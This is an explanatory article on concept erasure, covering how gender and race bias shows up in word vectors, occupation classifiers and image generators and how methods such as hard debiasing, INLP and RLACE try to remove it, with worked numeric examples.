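# Concept erasure in neural representations and image generators

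## What concept erasure is and how bias prompted it

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for editing a neural network to remove a chosen concept, such as gender, race or a painter's style, from what the network computes or produces. Some techniques change the vectors of numbers that a network computes for its inputs, while others change its weights, the numbers it learns during training. The work began around 2016 with attempts to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors, and it reached image generators in 2023. In both areas, when a test no longer finds the concept, it is hard to tell whether the edit removed the information or only hid it from that test.

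### Reading a concept from a vector

A recruiter might want software that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built such classifiers for *Bias in Bios* (2019), and researchers now often use their biographies to test erasure methods. Their invented example is Nancy Lee, a registered nurse. The software receives her biography without the sentence that states her job, and should predict "nurse" from the rest, which covers her degree and her experience in patient support and diabetes.

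A classifier works on numbers, so the text must first be turned into a *representation*, or embedding, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that stands for the input. The simplest kind has one slot for every word in the vocabulary, holding 1 if the word occurs in the biography and 0 if not. A second kind averages ready-made vectors for the individual words. De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained a recurrent neural network that reads the text in both directions and combines its internal states into one vector. Each biography has two labels. The *task label*, Y, is what the representation should help predict, here the occupation. The *concept label*, Z, is the attribute that someone wants to erase, here gender.

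A *linear classifier* multiplies each number in the vector x by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get the score w·x + b. With two classes, the sign of the score determines the class. With 28 occupations, the classifier computes a score for each one and predicts the occupation with the highest score. A two-class linear classifier divides the space with one flat boundary, so it misses any pattern that needs a curved or broken boundary.

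A *probe* is a classifier used to test whether representations contain information about Z. The researcher leaves the representations unchanged, trains the classifier to predict Z instead of Y, and checks whether it beats guessing. On a set with equal numbers of women and men, guessing scores 50%, so a probe that scores 68% has detected gender information in the vectors. If the probe scores only 50%, a more capable one might still detect it.

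*Projection* splits a vector into a part that lies along a given direction and a part perpendicular to it. For a direction g of length one, the part of x along g is (x·g)g, and subtracting it leaves x − (x·g)g. If x = (3, 4) and g = (1, 0), the part along g is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 4). If the first number tracked gender and the second tracked medical vocabulary, the subtraction would remove the gender information without changing the medical information. Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, none of them labeled "gender", so researchers must first estimate the direction, for instance from word pairs such as "she" and "he".

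### Occupation classifiers that err differently for women and men

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected their biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupational title. Sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 yielded 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The gender label comes from pronouns and has only two values, a simplification that De-Arteaga and colleagues write "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". Here "erases" refers to a harm, the omission or playing down of social groups, and not to concept erasure. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) try to define this harm in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*.

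Their measure of bias is the *true-positive-rate gap*. For one gender and one occupation, the true-positive rate is the share of people of that gender in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. The gap for women is their rate minus the men's. For surgeons, with the word-presence representation:

- Of every 200 women who are surgeons, the classifier labels 109 as surgeons, a rate of 54.5%.
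- Of every 200 men who are surgeons, it labels 142, a rate of 71%, so the gap for women is 54.5 − 71 = −16.5 percentage points.

Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier found, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a field even more male than the real one. Across the 28 occupations, the gap for women correlated with the share of women in the occupation at 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the representation. The classifier therefore tended to miss a larger share of whichever gender was already scarce in an occupation.

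The gap is calculated only from people who hold the job, so it misses anyone the classifier wrongly calls a surgeon. It also doesn't show that gender words caused the errors, since men and women in the same occupation may have different specialities and write about themselves differently. To isolate the effect of gender words, the team removed first names, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and left the rest of each biography unchanged. This changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies with the word-presence representation, 12.2% with averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the recurrent network.

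De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted gender words (first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs") from the biographies and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but their correlation with the share of women in each occupation remained between 0.71 and 0.74. They then trained classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text, using 1,000 women's and 1,000 men's biographies from each of 21 occupations so that occupation could not reveal gender. Accuracy was 65.5% with the word-presence representation and 68.2% with the recurrent network, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers call information that remains after such scrubbing *leakage*.

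Words like "husband" and "mother" carried some of the gender information, but the authors found so many words correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible. They compare scrubbing to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition, behind which the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes. This problem is a good part of the case for concept erasure, since it may be possible to remove gender from the vector that represents a text even when deleting words can't remove it from the text itself.

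### Stereotypes in word vectors and in pictures

The idea of cleaning the vector was by then three years old. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word2vec, a method that gives each word a vector based on the words that appear around it. They used a version trained on Google News text, with 300 numbers in each vector. Differences between such vectors can capture relations between words. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", but also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

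That famous example was not typical. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and showed each to ten crowd workers in the United States. At least half of the workers judged 72 of them gender-appropriate, such as sister–brother, and 29 stereotyped, such as nurse–surgeon. The evidence from occupations is firmer. The team projected occupation words onto the line from "she" to "he" and found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the "she" end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end. Positions along the line correlated at 0.51 with the crowd's ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. A second set of vectors, from a different algorithm and a crawl of the web, gave a similar order (a correlation of 0.81), so the bias probably did not come from Google News or word2vec alone. The 2016 paper did not measure any harm, and its example of a search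 engine that ranks John's page above Mary's was hypothetical. *Bias in Bios* later documented errors about real people.

In image generators, the stereotype is visible in the output. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators whose weights anyone can download. The prompts named no gender, but face-classification software labelled 76.4% of the images male. The share rose from 77.0% in version 1.5 to 81.0% in the later SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in SD 3 Medium. Depending on the model, 82% to 99% of the "scientists" were men, whereas women hold 48% of such jobs in US labour statistics. That category is broad and includes psychologists, but all four models also produced a smaller share of women than the roughly 20% found among physicists. Gupta and Brown checked the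 classifier by hand on only 50 images and agreed with it on 48, which is limited validation but enough for gaps of this size.

Commercial systems vary more. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) found that the overall share of images showing men ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. Men appeared in 93.0% of images for stereotypically male professions, 68.3% for neutral ones and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones. Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes, but by his own comparison figures, men hold 81.1%, 49.8% and 17.0% of those jobs in the United States, so the images overrepresented men in all three groups. Amplified stereotypes would have produced fewer men in the stereotypically female professions. Contreras works for the company that makes the testing tool, though a human rater agreed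 with the tool on 135 of 140 images.

The wording of a prompt also affects the bias. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney depicted a man in 82.1% of images when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role instead. For some systems, researchers disagree on the direction of the bias. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that three models mostly drew CEOs, pilots and scientists as men, while DALL-E 3 favoured women. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports that DALL-E 3 put women in only 3.2% of its images for gender-balanced occupations, while a rival, Ideogram, was close to even. The two studies covered different lists of occupations, and a company can change how a hosted model treats prompts at any time, so neither result looks safe as a general fact about DALL-E 3. The tilt towards men is best established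 for Stable Diffusion, the model used in most erasure research on images. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* also cites audits that found racial patterns, with software developers shown mostly as white men and housekeepers tending to be women of colour.

### How a diffusion model turns text into an image

Stable Diffusion is a *diffusion model*. Its developers train it by adding a known amount of random noise to an image and adjusting the network until it predicts that noise closely. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes part of the predicted noise and repeats, for 30 steps in Gupta and Brown's runs. To save computation, both training and generation use a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

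The prompt steers every step through layers called *cross-attention*. A text encoder turns each word or piece of a word into a vector c. The cross-attention layer multiplies c by separate weight matrices to get a key, k = W_k c, and a value, v = W_v c. Each region of the half-finished image supplies a third vector, the query. The layer compares the query with every key, converts the matches into proportions that add up to one, and gives the region a mix of the values in those proportions. A region whose query matches "doctor" therefore receives mostly the value for "doctor", which carries whatever the model learned to associate with that word, perhaps including a man's face. Other layers carry visual knowledge that does not depend on the wording. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) showed that cross-attention helps draw a car when the prompt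 contains "car", while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, contributes car features with or without the word.

Researchers first erased explicit images and artists' styles from the weights of diffusion models, and soon turned to bias. When Gandikota and colleagues published their method in March 2023, several artists had already sued the makers of Stable Diffusion, and the existing defences against explicit images were weak. The first version of Stable Diffusion shipped with a filter that any user with the code could switch off. For version 2.0, the developers retrained the model on filtered images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. A nudity detector still flagged 417 of the images it generated from 4,703 test prompts, down from 796 for version 1.4. In August 2023, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, used the same kind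 of weight edit for gender and racial bias in professions as for styles and nudity. Other researchers had already tackled bias in diffusion models separately, for example by projecting biased directions out of the text embedding.

### Three different aims

Because of this history, "erasure" now refers to several goals. The first is to make a concept *unreadable*, so that no probe can recover it from the representation. Any such claim holds only for the probes that researchers have tried, or for a class of probes covered by a theorem.

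The second is to stop a model from *using* the concept. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a linear erasure method of that name, acknowledges that "use" is often vague but gives a necessary condition: a model that uses gender must produce outputs that carry information about gender. So if probes at least as capable as the layers after the edit cannot read a concept, those layers cannot use it. A failed linear probe gives much weaker assurance that a deep nonlinear network cannot use the concept. A model can also barely use a concept that probes read easily. In the language model BERT, linear probes read a word's part of speech best from the earlier layers, yet erasing it hurt the model's word predictions most at layer 11. A model can also use a concept without producing unequal error rates. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their network still gave weight to the word "women" in occupations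 with little or no true-positive-rate gap.

The third aim is to stop a model from *generating* the concept, which researchers test by prompting the model and examining its output. A generator that no longer paints in a certain style when asked may have lost the ability, or its output may only be steered away from something it could still draw. Gandikota and colleagues define erasing a concept as preventing the model from generating it, but debiasing as generating it with evenly distributed attributes, such as women and men among the doctors. A model can do that only if it can still draw both, so debiasing an image generator means rebalancing gender, whereas researchers hoped to remove gender from the occupation classifier.

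## Finding gender or race in a representation

Projecting gender out of a vector requires a gender direction, which researchers can find in several ways. These methods need different data and can produce different directions from the same representations.

### Word pairs

The method of Bolukbasi and colleagues needs only a short list of word pairs that differ mainly in gender. A single pair is unreliable because words have other uses. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation and a verb, as in "man the station". The team therefore used ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, Mary–John, daughter–son and female–male. To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and tested whether each word's vector lay closer to the female or the male member of a pair. This test classified 92% of the words correctly with she–he, but only 75% with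 Mary–John.

The ten differences point in different directions because each pair has its own associations, some words have second meanings (one can "grandfather" a regulation), and word counts from a finite text are noisy. Instead of relying on any one difference, the team used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. The top component accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than it would for ten random vectors, so they took it as the gender direction g. The method can also keep several components where one is not enough.

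This direction reflects how people use words, which can differ from what the words mean. For example, "male" and "female" both fall on the female side of g, with "female" further out. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculated that phrases such as "male nurse" may be the reason.

### Group means and classifier weights

Biographies do not come in natural pairs, so researchers usually start with a set of them labeled for the concept. The simplest method averages the vectors in each group and subtracts one average from the other, which gives the *mean difference*, δ = E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) recommends this method for practical use, though a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its group. The paper also proposes a version based on the Tukey median, a central point chosen so that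 even the most uneven flat cut through it leaves as many examples as possible on the smaller side. Outliers hardly move that point, but finding it takes too much computation for vectors of 300 numbers or more.

Another option is to train a linear classifier to predict Z and take its weight vector w as the direction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues analyse the support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest gap between the groups. If a flat boundary can separate the groups, only the examples on their outer edges determine w. Bunching the interior examples in a corner instead of spreading them evenly would move the group means without changing w.

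### Four points and two gender directions

A small example shows how far apart the methods can land. Suppose the data consist of four vectors of two numbers each, all with equal weight:

| Vector | Group | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (−3, −2) | 0 | −3 | −1 |

The mean of group 1 is (1, 0) and the mean of group 0 is (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0). The two groups' scores along that direction overlap, so any cut-off puts at least one of the four vectors in the wrong group. The best separating classifier has the weights (1, −1). It subtracts the second number from the first, which gives 1 for every vector in group 1 and −1 for every vector in group 0.

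The second number averages zero in both groups, and on its own it gives no information about gender. But within each group it rises and falls with the first number, so subtracting it from the first cancels the variation that made the groups overlap. In a real representation, the second number might track a text's length or topic. The groups' averages differ along (1, 0), while (1, −1) is the best direction for telling the groups apart. These directions are 45 degrees apart and neither is wrong, so "the gender direction" means little unless a researcher names the method used to find it.

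Word pairs give the same direction as the mean difference here only if they are well matched. Pairing (3, 2) with (1, 2) and (−1, −2) with (−3, −2) gives a difference of (2, 0) for both pairs. Pairing (3, 2) with (−3, −2) and (−1, −2) with (1, 2) gives differences of (6, 4) and (−2, −4), and their top principal component points roughly along (1, 0.9). This component accounts for 95% of the variance in those differences, and most of that variance is unrelated to gender.

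The mean difference and the classifier's weights are still related. In a blog post, EleutherAI, a research group whose members also worked on LEACE, proved that any linear predictor of a two-valued concept that beats a constant guess must have weights with a positive inner product with δ. In the example, (1, −1)·(2, 0) = 2. The proof is by contradiction:

- If the inner product were zero or negative, the predictor's average score for group 1 would be no higher than its average score for group 0.
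- For a convex loss, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score.
- Replacing both groups' average scores with the overall average can then only lower the loss. But a predictor that gives everyone the same score is a constant guess, so the original predictor did no better than one.

The converse also holds. Any direction with a positive inner product with δ predicts gender better than a constant guess, given suitable scaling and the right constant, so half of all directions predict gender at least slightly. EleutherAI draws a practical lesson for doubtful labels. The network may use a concept that resembles the labelled one without matching it, and that concept's direction is unknown. As long as that direction predicts the labels better than a constant guess, δ is the only direction along which moving a vector is certain to shift the network's value for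 the concept the intended way.

### Why race needs more than one direction

With more than two groups there is no single difference to take. The general tool is the *cross-covariance* between the representation and the label. The label becomes a list of k numbers, one per group, with a 1 for the person's own group and 0 elsewhere. The cross-covariance matrix records how each number in the representation varies with each entry in that list, and *LEACE* gives its column for group j as

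P(Z = j) × (E[X | Z = j] − E[X]).

Each column is the vector from the overall mean to one group's mean, multiplied by that group's share of the data. For the four points, the columns are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), which lie along the same line as the mean difference.

The columns add up to zero because the group means, weighted by group size, average to the overall mean. Any k − 1 columns therefore determine the last. If three equally common groups have the means (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −3), the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the third is minus the sum of the other two. Two means lie on a line, three generally span a plane, and k means span up to k − 1 dimensions (fewer if they happen to line up). In *LEACE*'s experiment with BERT, the means for the 18 parts of speech spanned 17 dimensions.

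A researcher who records race only as "white" or "not white" will find one direction, and erasing it will leave the differences among Black, Asian and Latino people in the representation.

The k − 1 rule holds even for race classifiers that have one direction per group. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained linear probes on three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and obtained one "race direction" for each group. Such a probe turns the k scores into probabilities by comparing them with each other, so adding the same vector to every group's weights doesn't change the probabilities. Only the differences between the weight vectors matter, and k − 1 of these are independent.

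### What the labels leave out

An eraser can only target the concept that its labels define. The two pronoun-based labels in the biographies leave out anyone who goes by "they", so fitting the eraser doesn't force the edited vectors of nonbinary people to resemble anyone else's. A probe trained to identify nonbinary people might still work.

Labels for single words can be close to circular. For one experiment, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed earlier work in subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he". They labelled the 7,500 words closest to the result as male and the 7,500 closest to its opposite as female. A direction fitted to those labels is largely a refinement of the original difference between "he" and "she".

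Race is harder to label, since many texts only hint at it. Hu and colleagues used 17,281 sentences from hospital notes that annotators had labeled for race and ethnicity. Some sentences state race directly ("AA" for African American), while others imply it through language or country of origin, such as a patient's need for a Spanish interpreter. The scheme had five racial categories, but the data included no Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and only three Native American or Alaska Native patients. Hu and colleagues dropped both categories, so an eraser fitted to the remaining three categories would have no information about people in the dropped ones.

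They also checked which words each direction makes the model more likely to produce. The "White" direction learned from indirect cues favoured "Russia" in Qwen2.5 and "Kremlin" and "Putin" in Llama-3.1, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients. Erasing that direction would probably remove signs that a patient is Russian but leave many other signs that a patient is White.

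When a dataset doesn't include race, researchers may infer it from names. This mislabels some people, such as a Black man whose surname is more common among white people. A direction fitted to these labels then tracks having a distinctive name more than belonging to a group. A model's representations can also encode names' gender only weakly. *It's How You Ask* (2026) probed Llama-3.2-3B for the gender of the name at the end of a message, and the score peaked at 0.717, where 0.5 is chance. A probe for a gender-associated feature of the writing style reached 0.988. The experiment varied style independently of the name, so an eraser fitted to the names would probably leave the stronger style signal in place.

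Random labelling errors do less damage than systematic ones. If an annotator flips 10% of the labels at random in two equal groups, each group's mean moves towards the other, and on average the mean difference shrinks to 80% of its length but keeps its direction. A systematic error changes the direction too. For example, moving only (−1, −2) of the four points into group 0 changes the group means to (3, 2) and (−1, −0.67), and the direction from (1, 0) to about (1, 0.67).

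### How linearly language models encode these attributes

Every method so far looks for straight directions, which is only worthwhile if models store gender and race that way. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, tested this on eleven model families and eight datasets. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network with one hidden layer to predict identity groups from each model's final-layer vectors. Across all results, the linear classifier did better by only 0.08 standard deviations. The network did better on Jigsaw, a large hate-speech dataset, and on tweets labelled for African American English.

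The choice of dataset affected scores far more than the choice of classifier. On a precision-recall measure where 1 is perfect, average scores across model families ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 for the biographies and from 0.08 to 0.60 for three hate-speech datasets labelled by crowd workers. In Jigsaw, the workers marked every identity group that a comment mentioned, but in the other two datasets they marked only the groups that a text attacked, so a friendly mention of women counts as "no" there. The low scores could come from inconsistent labels as easily as from models that encode the groups poorly.

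The near-perfect scores for the biographies are also less impressive than they look, because a probe can succeed by detecting the pronouns that supplied the labels, if they are still in the text. De-Arteaga's team had far less success predicting gender from scrubbed biographies, though it used older and simpler representations.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) measures how much such explicit markers matter. Hai and Li used templates to build sentences that differ only in a phrase such as "White person" or "Black person", and trained linear probes for gender, race, religion and age on six models. They reported AUC, the chance that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example from the other. When every sentence carried a marker, AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When 30% of the sentences carried a marker and the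 rest had neutral wording and random labels, AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

Most of the drop comes from comparisons in which both sentences are neutral. These make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of all comparisons, and no probe can do better than chance on them. Even a probe that ranked every other pair correctly would have an AUC of only 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. Hai and Li attribute the remaining shortfall to training on only 300 sentences. The models were the same throughout, so a probe may perform poorly only because few of the texts mention the attribute. Detecting markers that are half as common takes about four times as many sentences, and with fewer, Hai and Li would call the result "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

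The evidence is therefore strong that language models keep explicit gender and race words in linearly readable form, but much weaker for attributes that a text only implies. Most of the models in these studies had at most 8 billion parameters.

### Present is not the same as used

A probe can detect a concept that the model barely uses, as the part-of-speech results for BERT suggest. The researcher trains the probe's weights separately from those of the network's next layer, so that layer may not use the information the probe finds.

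If the four points pass into a layer whose output depends only on the second number, the output carries no information about gender, because that number is 2 or −2 in both groups. A probe along (1, −1) applied to the points still separates the groups perfectly. If the layer's output depends only on the first number instead, it differs between the groups by 2 on average. The probe's score is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which of the two numbers the network uses.

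*It's How You Ask* infers from the weak decoding of names that names contribute less to the model's later computation. This may be true, but weak decoding is not enough to show it, because a network can give a large weight to a faint signal.

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the representation and observe the output. Hu and colleagues looked for neurons in the last four layers whose outputs pointed along the race directions. They then asked each model to guess a patient's race from a sentence with only indirect cues. Llama-3.1 labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. When the team set the neurons tied to explicit terms for Asian people to strongly negative values, the model stopped answering "Asian" in these cases, and about 80% of its answers became correct. Doing the same to the neurons tied to indirect cues left some of the errors, although those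 neurons had been more active before the change.

The 80% figure probably overstates how well the method works. The prompt offered three options, so any push away from "Asian" leaves only two, one of which is right. The prompt also asked directly for the patient's race, so the model drew on racial information, as expected. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation, where the prompt does not ask about race and its influence would be harder to spot.

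## Projecting out a direction, and why one projection was not enough

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the gender direction g to edit word vectors in two steps, together called *hard debiasing*. The first step, neutralising, applies to words that should have no gender. To find these words, the team listed the gendered ones and treated all others as neutral. They used dictionary definitions to identify 218 gendered words, then a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the Google News vectors. Neutralising subtracts the part of each neutral word's vector x that lies along g, leaving x − (x·g)g, and rescales the result to length one.

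The second step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It replaces the parts of their vectors perpendicular to g with the average of the two, ν. It then gives one word a positive part along g and the other an equal negative part, just long enough to bring each vector to length one:

ν ± √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

Take vectors of three numbers, with g = (1, 0, 0):

| Word | Original | After neutralising | After equalising |
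|---|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| grandmother | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) |
| grandfather | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4) |

The inner product of two word vectors measures how similar they are. The inner product of "babysit" is initially 0.94 with "grandmother" and −0.17 with "grandfather". Neutralising changes these to 0.8 and 0. "Babysit" is still more similar to "grandmother" because the two words also resemble each other in the second number. After equalising, both values are 0.4. The two values are equal for any neutralised word and any equalised pair, because the pair differs only along g and the neutralised word has no part along g.

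Equalising also removes differences that people may want to keep, such as the regulatory sense of "grandfather", which "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version that balances reducing bias against preserving the original similarities between words, but it removed less of the bias.

Hard debiasing reduced the share of the top 150 she–he analogies that crowd workers judged stereotyped from 19% to 6%. The word that relates to "she" as "doctor" relates to "he" was "nurse" in the original vectors and "physician" in the edited ones. Scores on three standard tests of word-vector quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

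The team was less sure about *indirect bias*, meaning gendered associations between two neutral words. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was among the five occupations furthest towards "softball" on the line from "football" to "softball". By the team's measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved into the top five and "receptionist" dropped out, though "bookkeeper" stayed. The example was encouraging, but the team had no ground truth for checking indirect bias more widely.

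### Words that still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, ran that wider check on the published hard-debiased vectors. They removed words that are gendered by definition, which left 26,189, and used the original vectors to measure how far each remaining word leaned towards "he" or "she". They then examined the debiased vectors of the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words.

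They first grouped the 1,000 vectors with k-means, which does not use the gender labels. The algorithm places two centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The two groups matched the words' original gender leaning with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

For a second test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 most biased words, half leaning toward each gender. They trained a nonlinear support vector machine on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. It correctly predicted the original leaning of 88.9% of the test words, down from 98.3% with the original vectors. They ran the same tests on GN-GloVe, a method that trains word vectors to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, which users can drop. Accuracy was 85.6% for clustering and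 96.5% for classification.

A linear classifier could also have separated most of these words, because the clustering assigned each vector to the nearer of two centres, which splits the space with a flat boundary. The failure therefore did not depend on the classifier being nonlinear. Hard debiasing had removed one direction and left others that separated the words nearly as well.

The reason is visible in the inner product of two word vectors, which has two parts:

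x·y = (x·g)(y·g) + x⊥·y⊥

Here x⊥ and y⊥ are the parts perpendicular to g. Projection deletes the first term and keeps the second. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that an occupation word's component along g has an average size of only 0.08. The first term is therefore about 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 for two typical occupations, so deleting it hardly changes their similarity. After projection, "nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg counted the male-leaning words among each occupation's nearest neighbours. Projection reduced the correlation between this count and the occupation's original bias only from 0.747 to 0.606.

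It is debatable how much of this is bias. The most male-leaning words included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and the most female-leaning included "bra", "mums" and "breastfeeding". An algorithm that separated sport from clothing and motherhood would score well on such a list, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to preserve the associations among words about football or fashion. But Gonen and Goldberg were concerned that a résumé classifier could learn a preference for men from some stereotyped words and extend it to others, without ever using "he" or "she". This could happen even if the words belong together for a good reason.

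### Repeating the projection

Gonen and Goldberg were also among the authors of a reply. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP, which learns the directions from labeled data instead of relying on a few word pairs. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept label Z.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which the weighted sum w·x is zero. For two classes, this replaces x with x − (x·w)w/(w·w).

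The next round trains a new classifier on the projected vectors. The process should stop when no linear classifier can beat guessing the most common label, though in practice the researcher sets the number of rounds. Each new direction is perpendicular to all earlier ones, so each round removes one dimension when the concept has two values.

In the earlier four-point data, the best separating classifier had the weights (1, −1). Projecting out that direction moves group 1 to (2.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), and group 0 to (1.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −2.5). The two numbers in each vector are now equal, so one coordinate is enough to describe it. Group 1 has the coordinates 2.5 and −1.5, and group 0 has 1.5 and −2.5. The first classifier now scores every vector at zero, so it can't separate the groups. But the group means are still 0.5 and −0.5, and a cut-off at 2 puts three of the four vectors in the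 right group. A second round could only remove the direction (1, 1), which would turn every vector into (0, 0). This would erase gender, but it would also erase the second number, which carried no gender information on its own.

Real word vectors have enough dimensions for many rounds of projection. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe vectors, another widely used set, with 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. They also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, the differences between the members of Bolukbasi's word pairs. Accuracy fell to 54.4% with INLP but only to 80.7% with the hand-picked directions, so learning the directions helped even when the number removed was the same.

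INLP also passed the clustering test. A measure of agreement between the k-means groups and gender fell from a perfect 100% to 0.31%. INLP did less well on the neighbour test, where the correlation between an occupation's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell from 0.852 to 0.734, about the same drop as Gonen and Goldberg found for hard debiasing. The two experiments used different vectors, so the comparison is rough, but 35 rounds of INLP don't seem to have reduced the neighbours' bias much. The paper acknowledges that much of this bias remains, and that a nonlinear classifier could still recover gender.

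To use INLP in a neural network, Ravfogel and colleagues apply the projection just before the last layer and retrain only that layer. They also noticed that gender can be unreadable across a whole dataset but still readable within one occupation, such as nursing. So for the occupation classifiers, they train each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation. BERT's vectors for the biographies needed 300 rounds, which lowered the accuracy of occupation predictions from 80.9% to 75.2%.

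### RLACE: training the projection against the classifier

The large number of rounds suggested that gender occupied dozens or even hundreds of directions, and the 2020 paper drew that conclusion. Two years later, some of the same researchers showed that it was wrong. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, defined the task as a game. Its two parts are a classifier with weights w and a projection P that removes a fixed number of directions, k:

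min over w, max over P of Σ loss(zₙ, w·Pxₙ)

The loss measures how badly the classifier predicts the concept label zₙ of example n. Training alternates between adjusting the classifier w to lower the loss and adjusting the projection P to raise it. The goal is a projection under which even the best classifier predicts the concept as poorly as possible. INLP, by contrast, optimises only the classifier and then deletes the direction it used.

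These can be different directions. For linear regression, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the best single direction to remove is the covariance between the vectors and the label. In the four-point data, that direction is (1, 0), whereas INLP would remove the regression weights, (1, −1). Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2) in each group, so one projection makes the groups identical and leaves the second number intact.

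For classification they had no such formula and had to search for P, which is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. If one deletes the first number and the other deletes the second, their average halves both. The practical method, RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), allows such averages during the search, which makes the optimisation much easier. In the GloVe experiment the result was close to a true projection.

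One direction turned out to be enough. On GloVe, removing a single direction with RLACE brought linear gender prediction down to almost 50%, which INLP had not reached after removing 20. The results for BERT's vectors, on the biographies, show what the extra directions cost:

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98% | 79.09% |
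| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.48% | 78.86% |

Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.52%. The vectors had been compressed to 300 dimensions, so INLP removed a third of them to achieve what RLACE did by removing one. How much performance drops depends on the network, though. After BERT itself was trained to predict occupations, removing 100 directions with INLP reduced performance by only 0.14 points.

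Haghighatkhah and colleagues got a similar result without a game. They projected out the mean difference between male-leaning and female-leaning words once. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on tests of association between names and stereotyped words, and improved the match with human ratings of word similarity. But most of these changes came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that the extra rounds were removing subtler forms of bias.

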